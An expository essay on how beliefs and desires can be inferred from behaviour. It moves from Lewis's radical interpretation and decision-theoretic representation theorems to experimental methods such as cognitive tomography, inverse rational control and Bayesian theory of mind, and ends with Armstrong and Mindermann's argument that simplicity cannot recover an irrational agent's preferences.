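The philosopher David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined an interpreter who wants to know what a man called Karl believes and desires. The interpreter starts out knowing nothing about Karl's mind but everything about him as a physical system, including the charge of every particle in his body, his whole physical history, and how his states depend causally on one another. Nobody could know all this, but Lewis used the case to ask how the physical facts about Karl determine what he believes.

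Lewis proposed six principles that a correct interpretation must satisfy. Four concern Karl's language, and the other two are the Rationalization Principle and the Principle of Charity.

Under the Rationalization Principle, the interpreter must ascribe beliefs and desires to Karl that give him good reasons for what his body does. If his arm goes up, for example, it must be a good thing, according to those beliefs and desires, for his arm to go up. Lewis hoped to state this in terms of decision theory. Karl's behaviour must have at least as high an expected utility, by the credences and utilities that the interpreter ascribes, as any other way he could have behaved at that moment.

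It is easy to find beliefs and desires that rationalise a piece of behaviour. If Karl raises his arm, he might be hailing a taxi, or he might believe that raising it prevents earthquakes. The Principle of Charity is meant to exclude the earthquake story. In its crude form, it requires the interpreter to ascribe beliefs and desires as close as possible to his own. Lewis preferred a version that allows for differences between Karl's life and ours. It requires that some common method of learning from evidence would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. It also requires that some common set of basic values, combined with each side's beliefs, would yield roughly that side's desires. The match is only rough because upbringing also matters. Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel.

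In the umbrella seller's case, the Rationalization Principle permits a credence in rain of either 0.5 or 0.8, each paired with a suitable assumption about how much he values money on dry days. Charity favours 0.8 and its paired assumption, since most people with his income who had read the same forecast would have that credence and value money that way.

Lewis thought that such principles settle what Karl believes because they define belief. In his view, we all share a common-sense theory of persons, and words such as "belief" and "desire" get their meaning from it. A system of states counts as someone's beliefs and desires if and only if it more or less conforms to that theory. The claim that almost every human being has such a system is then empirical, though we take it for granted. Lewis regarded decision theory as a tidy statement of the central platitudes of this common-sense theory,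 so he thought he could use it here without support from psychological research.

Donald Davidson defended a similar view but started from speech. Davidson (1974) argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* that an interpreter has to work out what a speaker believes and what her words mean at the same time, because he can't use either as evidence for the other until he partly understands both. He later proposed starting with which sentences a speaker would prefer to be true, using Jeffrey's decision theory to find out how strongly she believes each of them, and then assigning meanings that make most of the sentences she accepts true. Lewis thought Davidson gave too much weight to language, because beliefs also show in what people do without speaking.

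### Beliefs that no behaviour could reveal

Lewis argued in 1983 that rationalisation without charity would leave Karl's beliefs largely undetermined. In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Elliott (2021) reconstructs Lewis's argument using an idealised Karl who always updates by Bayes' rule, always maximises expected utility and never changes his basic values.

The argument concerns possible worlds that are exactly alike in everything Karl ever does and everything he ever sees, hears or feels. Suppose there are three such worlds, which differ only in what happens to his home town a century after his death. Elliott's numbers give two interpretations of Karl:

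| The town | Credence (ordinary interpretation) | Value | Credence (twisted interpretation) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Stays the same | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Flourishes | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

On the ordinary interpretation, Karl hopes that the town will flourish and thinks this more likely than either alternative. On the twisted one, he rules it out and would slightly dislike it. Both give the three worlds a total credence of 0.6, and both give them the same average value:

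(0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9) ÷ 0.6 = 7

(0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0 × 5) ÷ 0.6 = 7

The interpretations agree about all other worlds. Any act open to Karl includes either all three of these worlds or none of them, so every act has the same expected utility on both interpretations. Karl's experiences are the same in all three worlds, so new evidence either rules out all three or leaves their relative credences unchanged. The two interpretations therefore predict the same behaviour throughout Karl's life, and in every other life he might have had. The same construction works for any proposition that goes beyond his own acts and experiences, and most of what people have beliefs about does.

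An interpreter might do better if he could identify Karl's credences and values as separate brain states. Ordinary credences with twisted values give an average of 6, and twisted credences with ordinary values give 4.5, so Karl might behave differently if one state changed and the other stayed the same. But this doesn't rule out every rival interpretation. On one rival, Karl wants the town to decline and expects it to. His credences are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and his values are 9, 6 and 3, which also give an average of 7. Elliott shows that no recombination distinguishes this interpretation from the ordinary one.

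Lewis's solution was to limit which beliefs and desires are eligible. An interpretation is excluded if a more reasonable one fits just as well, and it is hard to see how a life like Karl's could make it reasonable to want his town to decline. This rules out the bizarre rivals, but Elliott notes that Lewis did little to spell out the limits or to show that they would exclude enough interpretations. Suppose we give Karl a credence of 0.2 in each future for the town, with values of 4, 7 and 10. The average is again 7. This Karl is less optimistic than the first but cares just as much, and he seems no less reasonable. Unless Karl's evidence supports one of the two sets of credences more strongly, charity gives no reason to choose between them.

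Lewis accepted that some of Karl's attitudes may be indeterminate, because no interpretation satisfies all the principles perfectly and there may be several equally good compromises. But he denied that two conflicting interpretations of Karl's beliefs could both satisfy all the principles perfectly. If someone proved that the known principles allowed this, he wrote in 1974, it would show we hadn't yet found all the principles. He called this a credo, acknowledging that it was a statement of faith. It also protects premise 3 from any counterexample, since Lewis can treat each one as evidence of a missing principle.

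### Choices with other evidence and choices with other options

Ramsey's and Savage's theorems seem to contradict Lewis. If someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, only one credence function fits those preferences, and it is natural to think that her choices reveal what she prefers. Elliott replies that the theorems require information about choices that an interpreter of Karl doesn't have.

Lewis's interpreter knows what Karl does and what he would have done if his evidence had been different. To apply the theorems, the interpreter would need to know what Karl would choose if his options were different. Suppose Karl can get to work by train, by bus, by bicycle or on foot, and likes them in that order. He takes the train, which shows only that he likes the train best. To find out whether he prefers cycling to walking, the interpreter needs a case in which Karl learns only that he will either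 cycle or walk. But Karl learns through his senses, and he always learns more than that from them. If he sees snow on the railway line and a notice cancelling the buses, his decision will also depend on what he thinks of cycling in snow.

Elliott argues that the interpreter can't solve this problem by using facts about what Karl would choose from any list of options, because those facts wouldn't reveal his actual preferences. At any moment Karl could do many things, including dancing in the street. To choose from a list containing only cycling and walking, he would have to believe that everything else had become impossible. This is much stronger than believing that he will cycle or walk, and it would force him to rethink how the world works. His choice would then show what he prefers given those beliefs rather than his current ones.

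The objection has less force for small changes, as Elliott allows. Replacing the walker's umbrella with a heavier one hardly affects her beliefs about the weather, so her choices can still put bounds on her credence in rain. The objection is much more damaging to the idea that choices could determine a person's credence in every proposition, because that would require comparing options very remote from that person's life.

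### The trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, attack the constitutive version by examining the theorems themselves. They assume that there is a fact about what a person called Karla believes, and ask whether an interpreter could deduce it from the physical facts with the help of decision theory. They argue that every existing theorem has at least one of three defects:

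- It underdetermines her beliefs, leaving several incompatible credence functions that fit.
- It is inapplicable to ordinary people, because nobody's preferences come close to meeting its conditions.
- It needs inaccessible information, which the interpreter can't get from the physical facts.

Jeffrey's theory has the first defect. In Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example, one proposition is that it will snow in London in December and Karla will have a successful career. The other is the same except that the snow is in Copenhagen. Suppose Karla's credence in the London proposition is 0.30 and its utility is 1, while her credence in the Copenhagen proposition is 0.31 and its utility is 0.8. The transformation used for the gardener, with c equal to 0.4, reverses the order of these credences, changing them to 0.42 and about 0.41. Her preferences therefore don't determine which proposition she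 thinks more likely. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson state the point more generally, but in Jeffrey's theory the order can change only if she values the two propositions differently.

Savage's theorem avoids this by requiring much more of Karla's preferences, and so has the second defect. She must rank acts that have the same outcome whatever happens. If she thinks that a meteorite might soon wipe out humanity, such an act would have to lead to the same outcome whether that happens or humanity lasts for another 200,000 years, which is impossible. A more recent theorem by Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu needs only two such acts, but even those are impossible.

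Two extensions of Jeffrey's theory have the third defect. James Joyce adds comparisons of confidence as a separate starting point, so the interpreter must already know which of two propositions Karla believes more strongly. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. Karla might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. The interpreter can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer, but no choice between meals will show her preference between the two conditionals.

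These points refute an interpretationist who relies on the theorems, but it is less clear that they refute Lewis. Elliott argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis required people to be only approximately rational, and never took common sense to credit them with the ideal rationality of Bayesian models. If he is right, the fact that nobody satisfies Savage's axioms is no objection to Lewis. Lewis also didn't require his interpreter to discover preferences first, and was willing to let him try every complete set of beliefs and desires to see which fitted best.

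Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that charity can't identify Karla's beliefs unless the interpreter already knows her priors and how she understands her evidence. This is a serious difficulty for an interpreter who works one step at a time, but one who tests complete interpretations can treat Karla's priors as another unknown. That interpreter must then rely mostly on charity, though, and Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that three charitable people with different beliefs and values would interpret Karla in three different ways. Lewis's theory may therefore escape the trilemma, but only by giving up much of the precision that decision theory was supposed to provide.

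### The monk with no preferences

In "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek describe a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences. He is almost certain that the sun will set and fairly confident that it will rain, but he has freed himself from desire. If every outcome has a utility of 0 for him, every act has an expected utility of 0 whatever his credences are. Everything he does is then equally reasonable on any credence function, so the Rationalization Principle places no limit on what he believes, even though he seems to have definite opinions about the weather.

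Lewis had already revised his theory in a way that could deal with the monk. Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, compared Karl to a mass-produced calculator. In calculators of that model, a certain hardware state counts as having a particular number in register 17 because of what that state normally does. If a defect makes the state behave differently in one calculator, we would still say that the calculator has that number in its register, because we interpret the state by its usual role in calculators of that model. A person's beliefs likewise depend on the roles that his states typically play in people like him. The monk has a credence of 0.7 in rain if he is in a state that leads most people to act in ways that suit that credence.

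The revision works for a monk among ordinary human beings but not for a species of only such monks, because their states have no typical effect on choice. Lewis also admitted that it may be unclear which group counts as someone's kind. If different groups yield different interpretations, that person's attitudes are to that extent indeterminate.

Another reply is to consider what the monk would do if he wanted something. Ramsey described a degree of belief as the extent to which we are "prepared to act on it", and a person can be prepared to act without having reason to. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, also resists the common view that such cases rule out any account centred on preferences. But the hypothetical monk might not share the real monk's credences. If he came to long for sunshine, wishful thinking might lower his credence in rain, just as a stranger's offer of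 a bet can change what a racegoer believes about a horse. The reply therefore has to specify that his desires change while his credences stay the same, so it can't serve as a definition of credence, though it can still describe what credences normally do.

Eriksson and Hájek concluded that credence is a primitive concept, which we understand through its place in our best theory of rational belief and decision and don't need to define in terms of bets or preferences. Primitivism can accommodate the monk, but it doesn't answer Lewis's question of how physical facts determine what someone believes, or give an observer a rule for deciding whether an unfamiliar agent has credences at all. It is compatible with the explanatory version, since a scientist can use a concept to explain something without having defined it.

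### Why fitting a representation isn't enough

A further difficulty is that even agents whose preferences satisfy all the axioms can be represented in more than one way. The philosopher Lyle Zynda described an alternative in 2000. He multiplied an agent's credence in each proposition by 9 and added 1, so that her new degrees of belief run from 1, for what she is sure is false, to 10, for what she is sure is true. To choose between acts, she subtracts 1 from her degree of belief in each state, multiplies the result by the utility of the act's outcome in that state, and adds up the products.

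Suppose the woman with the umbrella has a credence of 0.3 in rain. On Zynda's scale, her degrees of belief are 3.7 in rain and 7.3 in dry weather.

| | Expected utility | Zynda's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × (−1) = −1 | 2.7 × (−1) + 6.3 × (−1) = −9 |
| Leave it at home | 0.3 × (−5) + 0.7 × 0 = −1.5 | 2.7 × (−5) + 6.3 × 0 = −13.5 |

Zynda's rule always gives nine times the expected utility, so the two descriptions predict the same choices. But the new degrees don't obey the rules of probability. Her degrees for rain and for dry weather add up to 11, while her degree for "rain or dry weather", which is certain, is 10. Her preferences alone therefore can't show that her degrees of belief are coherent.

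An interpretationist can reply that Zynda's scale relates to credence as Fahrenheit does to Celsius. This is largely right, since both descriptions agree about which propositions the agent believes more strongly and about the relative size of the differences. Zynda's case is a weaker threat to interpretationism than Karl's home town or Karla's snow, where the rival interpretations disagree about what the agent thinks more likely. But it does refute the claim that preferences alone can show that people's beliefs have the structure of probabilities.

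Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, make a more general case against defining credences by the theorems. A cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank clerk, but it isn't one. Similarly, a theorem can establish that someone's preferences match those of a possible person with certain credences, but not that she has those credences. If Sherlock Holmes kept his preferences but acquired Moriarty's credences and utilities, the theorem would still ascribe Holmes's old credences to him.

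A further assumption must therefore connect the theorem's numbers with real credences. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this assumption fails both as an empirical claim and as a definition.

The claim that ordinary people have the credences the theorem assigns them conflicts with the evidence. Many people will cross town to save 10 dollars on a 50-dollar grocery bill, but not on a 2,295-dollar computer. Experiments have found systematic violations of the axioms, and other theories predict choices better than expected utility theory does. A defender could say that the theorem gets people's credences approximately right, but then we learn little from it beyond what we already knew, such as that people will usually stake more on what they are more confident of. If the defender instead restricts the claim to people who satisfy all the axioms, there is no evidence for it, because nobody has observed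 such people.

If the assumption is a definition, it can't be false, but then most people have no credences, because their preferences violate the axioms. Decision theory also becomes useless as advice, because anyone who had credences in the defined sense would already maximise expected utility.

This argument is convincing against defining credence by preference alone. It has less force against Lewis, because the role he gives to belief also includes responding to evidence. Meacham and Weisberg themselves note, following David Christensen, that beliefs are connected to perception, memory, anger and fear as well as preference. A person who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room when she sees one. An interpreter who considered only her choice would conclude that she believes cockroaches are dangerous, while one who also considered her fear and what she has read about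 insects would not.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can hold a sensible conversation for an hour but has, in his view, no intelligence. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints its next line. Block took this to show that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

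The same design works for choices under uncertainty. A robot could have a table that lists every sequence of sights and sounds it could encounter, with an act beside each. Its programmers fill in the table by working out what someone with a prior of 0.1 in rain, who learns by Bayes' rule and dislikes getting wet, would do after each sequence. The robot then carries an umbrella on the same mornings as such a person would. An interpretation that ascribes these credences to the robot fits its behaviour perfectly, but the programmers did the calculations with credences, and the robot only looks up acts in the table.

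Lewis can judge the robot by more than its behaviour, since his interpreter also knows about its inner workings. But he tended to treat a person's whole system of beliefs and desires as the unit of interpretation, because he thought common sense was little guide to how it divides into parts. The robot's position in its table can play the role of such a system. Each new experience moves the robot to the position that matches the updated credences, and each position produces the act that is rational given those credences. If belief requires no more than this, the robot has credences.

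An interpretationist can accept this result or require that beliefs and desires be separate states. Lewis expressed some sympathy for the second option in 1983, when he suggested identifying particular attitudes with parts of a person's physical state. The robot would not meet this requirement. When someone who often gets wet buys a better coat, a single change in how much she minds rain affects many of her later decisions, while her beliefs about the weather stay the same. The robot has no part that could change in this way, so the programmers would have to rewrite the entries one by one.

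Critics of Block often object that the table would be impossibly large. A robot that made just 300 yes-or-no observations would need about 10⁹⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody who copes with new situations over a lifetime can be using a complete table, so a real agent's behaviour must come from some process that needs less memory. But the objection doesn't help an interpretationist who claims that credences consist in fitting the right interpretation, because a claim about what something consists in must also hold for imaginary cases.

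### What survives of each version

The constitutive version needs to give up premise 3. Limits on eligibility exclude wild interpretations, and appeal to typical roles allows for exceptions like the monk, but neither provides a single best credence function for an ordinary person. Lewis suggested that where the best interpretations conflict, we might count only the attitudes they share as Karl's. People then have credences, but many are vague. Karl might be fairly confident that his town will survive him, with no fact about whether his credence is 0.7 or 0.8. This position is coherent, but it still rests on premise 1. Primitivists reject that premise, and Block's machine makes it harder to accept unless the interpretation has to match the agent's inner organisation.

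The explanatory version doesn't need premise 1, and an observer can strengthen it by gathering more evidence. Suppose a woman hears on the radio that the chance of rain is 30 per cent. She brings in her washing, which would be worthwhile at any chance above 10 per cent, and takes an umbrella, which would be worthwhile above 20 per cent. She doesn't cancel her picnic, which would be worthwhile only above 50 per cent. When the forecast rises to 60 per cent, she cancels it. A credence in rain that guides all three decisions explains this simply. An explanation based on habits would need a separate habit for each decision, and would also have to explain why she responds sensibly to a figure she has just heard.

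Her behaviour is good evidence that she has some state that varies with the evidence for rain and affects several different decisions. If the observer is right about what she values, it is also evidence that this state corresponded to a credence between 0.2 and 0.5 before the forecast changed. It is weaker evidence that she maximises expected utility, because someone following a cruder rule could make the same decisions. It provides almost no evidence about her credences on matters that don't affect what she does.

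Explanation can still give some guidance when behaviour fits more than one interpretation. If most people with Karl's upbringing care about their home towns, he is more likely to care about his, which counts against the twisted interpretation even though it predicts the same acts. Charity is then ordinary evidence about what people are like rather than part of the definition of belief, and other evidence can outweigh it. If Karl's diary showed that he had loathed the town since childhood, the observer would have to reconsider.

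## How do experimenters recover beliefs from behaviour?

If beliefs explain behaviour, an observer can compare rival explanations by how probable each one makes the behaviour. Psychologists and neuroscientists do this with explicit models, in three steps:

1. Write down a model that gives the probability of each action for an agent with certain beliefs, certain goals and a certain amount of noise in its choices.
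2. For each candidate combination of beliefs, goals and noise, compute how probable the agent's actual actions are.
3. Use Bayes' rule to turn these probabilities into credences about the agent.

In symbols,

P(beliefs, goals, noise given actions) ∝ P(actions given beliefs, goals, noise) × P(beliefs, goals, noise)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the experimenter's prior, and the result is a set of the experimenter's credences about the agent's credences. The experimenter uses Bayes' rule here whether or not the agent does.

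The model needs noise because real agents make slips. If it assumed that the agent always takes the best option, a single slip would rule out the correct hypothesis. Most models therefore use the softmax rule, on which the agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of b times its expected utility. When b is 0 the agent chooses at random, and when b is large it nearly always picks the best option. With two options, the rule becomes

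P(left) = logistic(b × difference in expected utility)

where logistic(x) is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

### Separating belief from noise

Suppose a reward of 10 is in one of two boxes and an agent may open only one. If its credence that the reward is in the left box is 0.6, the expected reward is 6 for opening the left box and 4 for opening the right. The difference is 2, so when b is 0.5 the agent picks left with probability logistic(1), or 73.1 per cent.

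A more confident but more erratic agent could behave the same way. With a credence of 0.9 the expected rewards are 9 and 1, a difference of 8, and if b is 0.125 the probability is again logistic(1). Watching more of these choices would never distinguish the two agents, nor would checking how consistent they are, because each would repeat its previous choice 61 per cent of the time. Raising the reward to 20 wouldn't help either, since it doubles both differences.

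Unequal rewards do distinguish them. Suppose the reward is 4 if it is on the left and 10 if it is on the right.

| Reward if left, reward if right | Picks left: credence 0.6, b = 0.5 | Picks left: credence 0.9, b = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 20, 20 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 4, 10 | 31.0% | 58.1% |

The reason is that the point of indifference doesn't depend on b. If the rewards are L and R and the credence in left is p, the agent is indifferent when p × L = (1 − p) × R, which means that

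L ÷ R = (1 − p) ÷ p

This ratio is 2/3 for a credence of 0.6 and 1/9 for a credence of 0.9. With a reward of 10 on the right, the first agent is indifferent when the left reward is about 6.7, and the second when it is about 1.1. If the left reward is between those two figures, the first agent usually picks right and the second usually picks left. The method assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same to the agent in either box, since state-dependent utility would also move the point of indifference.

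The experimenter doesn't have to find that point exactly. The natural logarithm of the odds of picking left equals b times the difference in expected reward. For the first agent it is 1 with equal rewards and −0.8 with rewards of 4 and 10, so

b × (20p − 10) = 1

b × (14p − 10) = −0.8

Dividing the second equation by the first eliminates b and gives p = 0.6, so b = 0.5. In practice, the experimenter observes only a limited number of choices. If the agent picks left three times out of ten when the rewards are 4 and 10, that result is about five times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. An experimenter who began with equal credences in the two should then have a credence of about 0.83 in the first.

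Noise also provides information. With equal rewards, an agent that never made mistakes would pick left every time whether its credence was 0.6 or 0.9, and the experimenter would learn only that its credence was above 0.5. A noisy agent picks left more often the more it expects to gain from it, so once the experimenter has estimated b, the frequency of left choices makes the agent's credence easier to measure.

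### Cognitive tomography

In *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2013) applied the method to people's beliefs about how probable different kinds of face are, which people can't easily put into words. "Tomography" refers to medical scanners, which reconstruct a solid structure from many flat measurements. In this study, the measurements are simple choices, and the structure is a probability distribution over faces.

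Each face had a position on a two-dimensional map, whose axes were the two main ways that face shape varied across a large sample of scans. A person's subjective distribution assigns a probability to every position on the map. Ten people each did one task in which they picked the more familiar of two faces and another in which they picked the odd one out of three.

In the model of the familiarity task, the person compares the probabilities of the two faces and usually picks the more probable one. In the odd-one-out task, the person considers three hypotheses. Under each, two of the pictures are blurred views of a single face and the third shows a different face. In 90 per cent of trials the three faces were equally far apart on the map, so only the subjective distribution could favour one hypothesis over another. When two pictures differ slightly, the cause may be blur or two different faces,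 and two faces are more likely in a region of the map where the person thinks faces are common. The model therefore predicts that people are quicker to tell apart faces of a familiar kind.

Houlsby and colleagues then inverted both models. For each person and task, they computed which subjective distributions would make that person's answers probable, averaging over possible amounts of blur, bias and noise. They didn't have to infer anyone's goals, because the instructions had set them.

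The distributions differed greatly between people but were similar for the same person across the two tasks. One person's two distributions were closer to each other than the distributions of different people doing the same task. This difference was highly significant when the different people were doing the familiarity task (p = 0.00005) and only just significant when they were doing the odd-one-out task (p = 0.047). The distribution that Houlsby and colleagues estimated from a person's familiarity judgements also predicted that person's odd-one-out choices as accurately as the distribution estimated from those choices.

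Simply calling the most or least familiar face the odd one out could also produce this pattern, but models that used that rule predicted much worse, and sometimes hardly better than chance. Replacing each subjective distribution with a smooth bell-shaped one with the same average and spread also made the predictions worse in both tasks, so the fine detail of the distributions mattered. Houlsby and colleagues also compared their method with a standard machine-learning classifier that learned each person's answers directly, without assuming any subjective distribution. Their method did better on familiarity (p = 0.023), but its advantage on the odd-one-out task fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.076). The classifier could not use what it had learned in one task to predict answers in the other.

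People gave the same answer to a repeated question 76 per cent of the time in the familiarity task and 62 per cent in the other. The more consistent people also had more similar distributions across the two tasks, with a correlation of 0.69. Houlsby and colleagues conclude that noise in people's responses causes most of the mismatch between tasks. This is plausible, but the two boxes show that inconsistency can have other causes. Someone who finds most faces about equally familiar would also give inconsistent answers.

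Cognitive tomography recovers the agent's own representation rather than an observer's opinion of it. Nobody knows the participants' true distributions, so the evidence that the method works is that it predicts new choices, and the strongest evidence comes from predicting choices in a different task. The recovered representation is narrower than a full credence function because it covers only two features of one kind of object.

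A later method covers more concepts, but its results are further from credences. Caplette and Turk-Browne (2024), in *Computational reconstruction of mental representations using human behavior*, asked people what they saw in images made of random visual features from a neural network. By linking the meanings of the answers to the features in the images, they reconstructed how people picture various concepts and predicted responses in a new task. The reconstructions describe what someone thinks a thing looks like, but don't include the probability they assign to its being present.

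### Inverse rational control

Inverse rational control is a method for recovering a forager's changing beliefs and its ideas about how its surroundings work. It assumes that the animal acts sensibly given its own picture of the world, even if that picture is wrong. The neuroscientist Xaq Pitkow explained the procedure to Cashin-Garbutt (2021) in *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*. The experimenter creates a family of artificial agents, each of which behaves optimally for a different world, gives them the animal's task and finds which one best matches the animal.

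In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) tested the method on a simulated agent that foraged at two boxes. Food worth 1 unit appeared in each box and disappeared again at random. Each box showed a colour that tended to be redder when there was food inside. The agent lost 0.3 units for opening a box and 0.4 for walking from one to the other, and gained 0.2 for resting halfway between them. It knew how the task worked in outline but had some of the numbers wrong. In the first box, for example, food appeared with a probability of 0.15 per time step and disappeared with a probability of 0.05, but the agent assumed 0.2 and 0.1.

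These errors affect the agent's credences in a way that is easy to follow if we ignore the colours. Just after it opens the box, the agent knows that there is no food left, so its credence in food is 0. One step later its credence is 0.2, and after another step it is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

because any food that was there stays with probability 0.9 and an empty box fills with probability 0.2. The correct figures are 0.15 and 0.27, so the agent is too optimistic soon after a visit. If it stays away for a long time, its credence settles at 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1), or 0.67, when the true chance is 0.75. An agent with these beliefs will tend to return too early, and that is the kind of behaviour from which an experimenter can work backwards.

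The experimenters recorded 5,000 time steps of the agent's actions and the cues it saw. They guessed the rates and costs that the agent assumed, and used that guess to estimate its credences at each step. They then adjusted the rates and costs to make the agent's actions more probable, and repeated the process until the fit stopped improving. The estimated credences correlated strongly with the agent's true ones. A new agent built with the estimated rates and costs also behaved much like the original, opening boxes and moving between them about as often.

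Some of the estimates were off, however. In the fitted model, food appeared faster and disappeared more slowly than the agent assumed. An agent with those beliefs should have opened the boxes more often than this one did, but the fitted model also had a higher cost for opening them, which offset the difference. Wu and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to limited data and expect it to shrink with more. Until it does, an error about what the agent believes can go unnoticed because an opposite error about what it wants offsets it, just as noise can offset confidence in the choice between two boxes.

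*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to movement through continuous space, using a simulated version of a navigation task called "catching fireflies". In the foraging study the experimenters could see every cue the agent saw, but here part of the noise is inside the agent's senses, so the experimenter has to average over everything the agent might have perceived. Kwon and colleagues trained a single neural network to act well for any setting of the task's parameters, then searched for the setting that made the target agent's movements most probable. They call an agent "rational but not optimal" if it acts well on a flawed picture of the world.

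All these agents were artificial. Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, added brain activity to the method, but both the activity and the foraging were simulated. Simulations are a sensible place to start because the experimenter can compare the estimated credences with the real ones, which is impossible with an animal. They show that the method recovers an agent's beliefs when the agent has beliefs and costs of the kind the model assumes, but not that any animal is such an agent. In Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts*, Pitkow proposes checking whether the modelled thoughts and a real brain's representations of them change in parallel. If they do, researchers can be more confident that the model has captured the relevant computations.

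### How people infer each other's beliefs

People also infer beliefs from behaviour when they watch someone else act. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) asked whether a Bayesian model could predict these inferences. They called the model a Bayesian theory of mind. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to understand others in terms of mental states.

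In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch. There are Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks, but the campus has only two parking spaces. He can see the Korean truck in the nearer space, but a building hides the other space. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and buys Korean food. Most people conclude that he likes Mexican food best and thought the Mexican truck would be in the hidden space, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

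The student's walk is a version of Ramsey's detour at the crossroads. Suppose Mexican food is worth 4 units more to him than Korean and going round the building costs 1. Unless he hoped for Lebanese food, which his turning back rules out, the walk makes sense only if his credence that the Mexican truck is there exceeds 0.25, or 0.5 if he prefers Mexican food by only 2 units, so an observer has to infer his belief and his desire together. For a single action, the model does this with the formula

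P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation given action) ∝ P(action given new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs given percepts, old beliefs) × P(percepts given situation) × P(old beliefs, desires, situation)

The first term on the right models choice as a softmax, the second models the student's own belief updating, the third depends on what is in his line of sight, and the last is the observer's prior.

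Sixteen participants watched animations of this kind, in which the student was a triangle on a grid. They rated how much he wanted each food and what he had believed about the far space before he set off. Baker and colleagues analysed 73 scenarios, leaving out five in which no rational agent would have moved as the triangle did. In a second experiment, participants knew which of three food carts the agent preferred and had to use his path to work out where the carts were.

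The researchers compared the full model with three simpler ones. One assumed that the agent always knows where the trucks are, another assumed that the agent doesn't mind how far it walks, and the third used only cues from movement, such as whether the agent was heading towards a truck. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and participants' average judgements.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
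|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model is clearly best for desires and cart locations, but the movement-cue model does just as well for beliefs. Baker and colleagues reply that the cue model's predictions mostly form two clusters with little variation within each, and that they had to fit its weights separately for each experiment, with ten weights in the first and 48 in the second. The full model used the same principles in both. Even so, the belief ratings alone are weak evidence that people reason in the way the full model describes.

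The full model is also less precise about desires than the correlation of 0.91 suggests. The scenarios fell into seven types, according to which trucks were present and what the agent did. Within a type, the model's predictions about desires explained almost none of the remaining variation in people's ratings, while its predictions about beliefs explained a little.

Unlike cognitive tomography, this model predicts which beliefs an observer will attribute to someone else. The triangle has no beliefs, so the participants' answers couldn't be right or wrong. A high correlation shows that people ascribe beliefs much as a Bayesian observer would who assumes that others act efficiently to get what they want. It doesn't show that those ascriptions are true of real students looking for lunch, or that people do the full calculation. Baker and colleagues place their claim at Marr's computational level,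 and suggest that people might estimate the desires first and then use them to estimate the beliefs.

The researchers had to design the model for the food-truck task by hand, deciding in advance which mental states mattered. *AutoToM* (2025) automates this step by proposing a model of the agent, carrying out the Bayesian inference, and adjusting the model if it is unsuitable. A model with only goals might be enough for a character who can see everything, while a model of a character with a limited view must also include beliefs. Automation allows the method to be used on many more kinds of problem. But a wider choice of models also gives more ways to explain the same behaviour, so the method needs a criterion for which explanations are acceptable.

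### Why simplicity doesn't settle the matter

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether a machine that learns what people want by watching them could work out someone's goals without knowing in advance how rational that person is. They argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour is not enough.

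They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents its goals, and a planner, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all its rationality and bias. The observer knows everything the agent would do in every situation, and has to find the goals and the planner that produced it. Any goals at all will fit, because there is always a planner that would turn them into exactly that behaviour. In the case of the woman who takes an umbrella on dark mornings, the observer could say that she dislikes getting wet and chooses sensibly. But three other descriptions fit everything she does equally well:

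- She has no preferences, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever she wants.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, for its own sake, and she always does what she wants.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does in each situation, and she always does what she least wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The simplest description of any kind that fits the woman includes a planner and goals, so one short extra instruction makes the program work out her behaviour. A few more instructions turn that behaviour into any of the three odd descriptions, so none of them can be much more complex than the simplest description. The argument assumes a programming language in which these instructions are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

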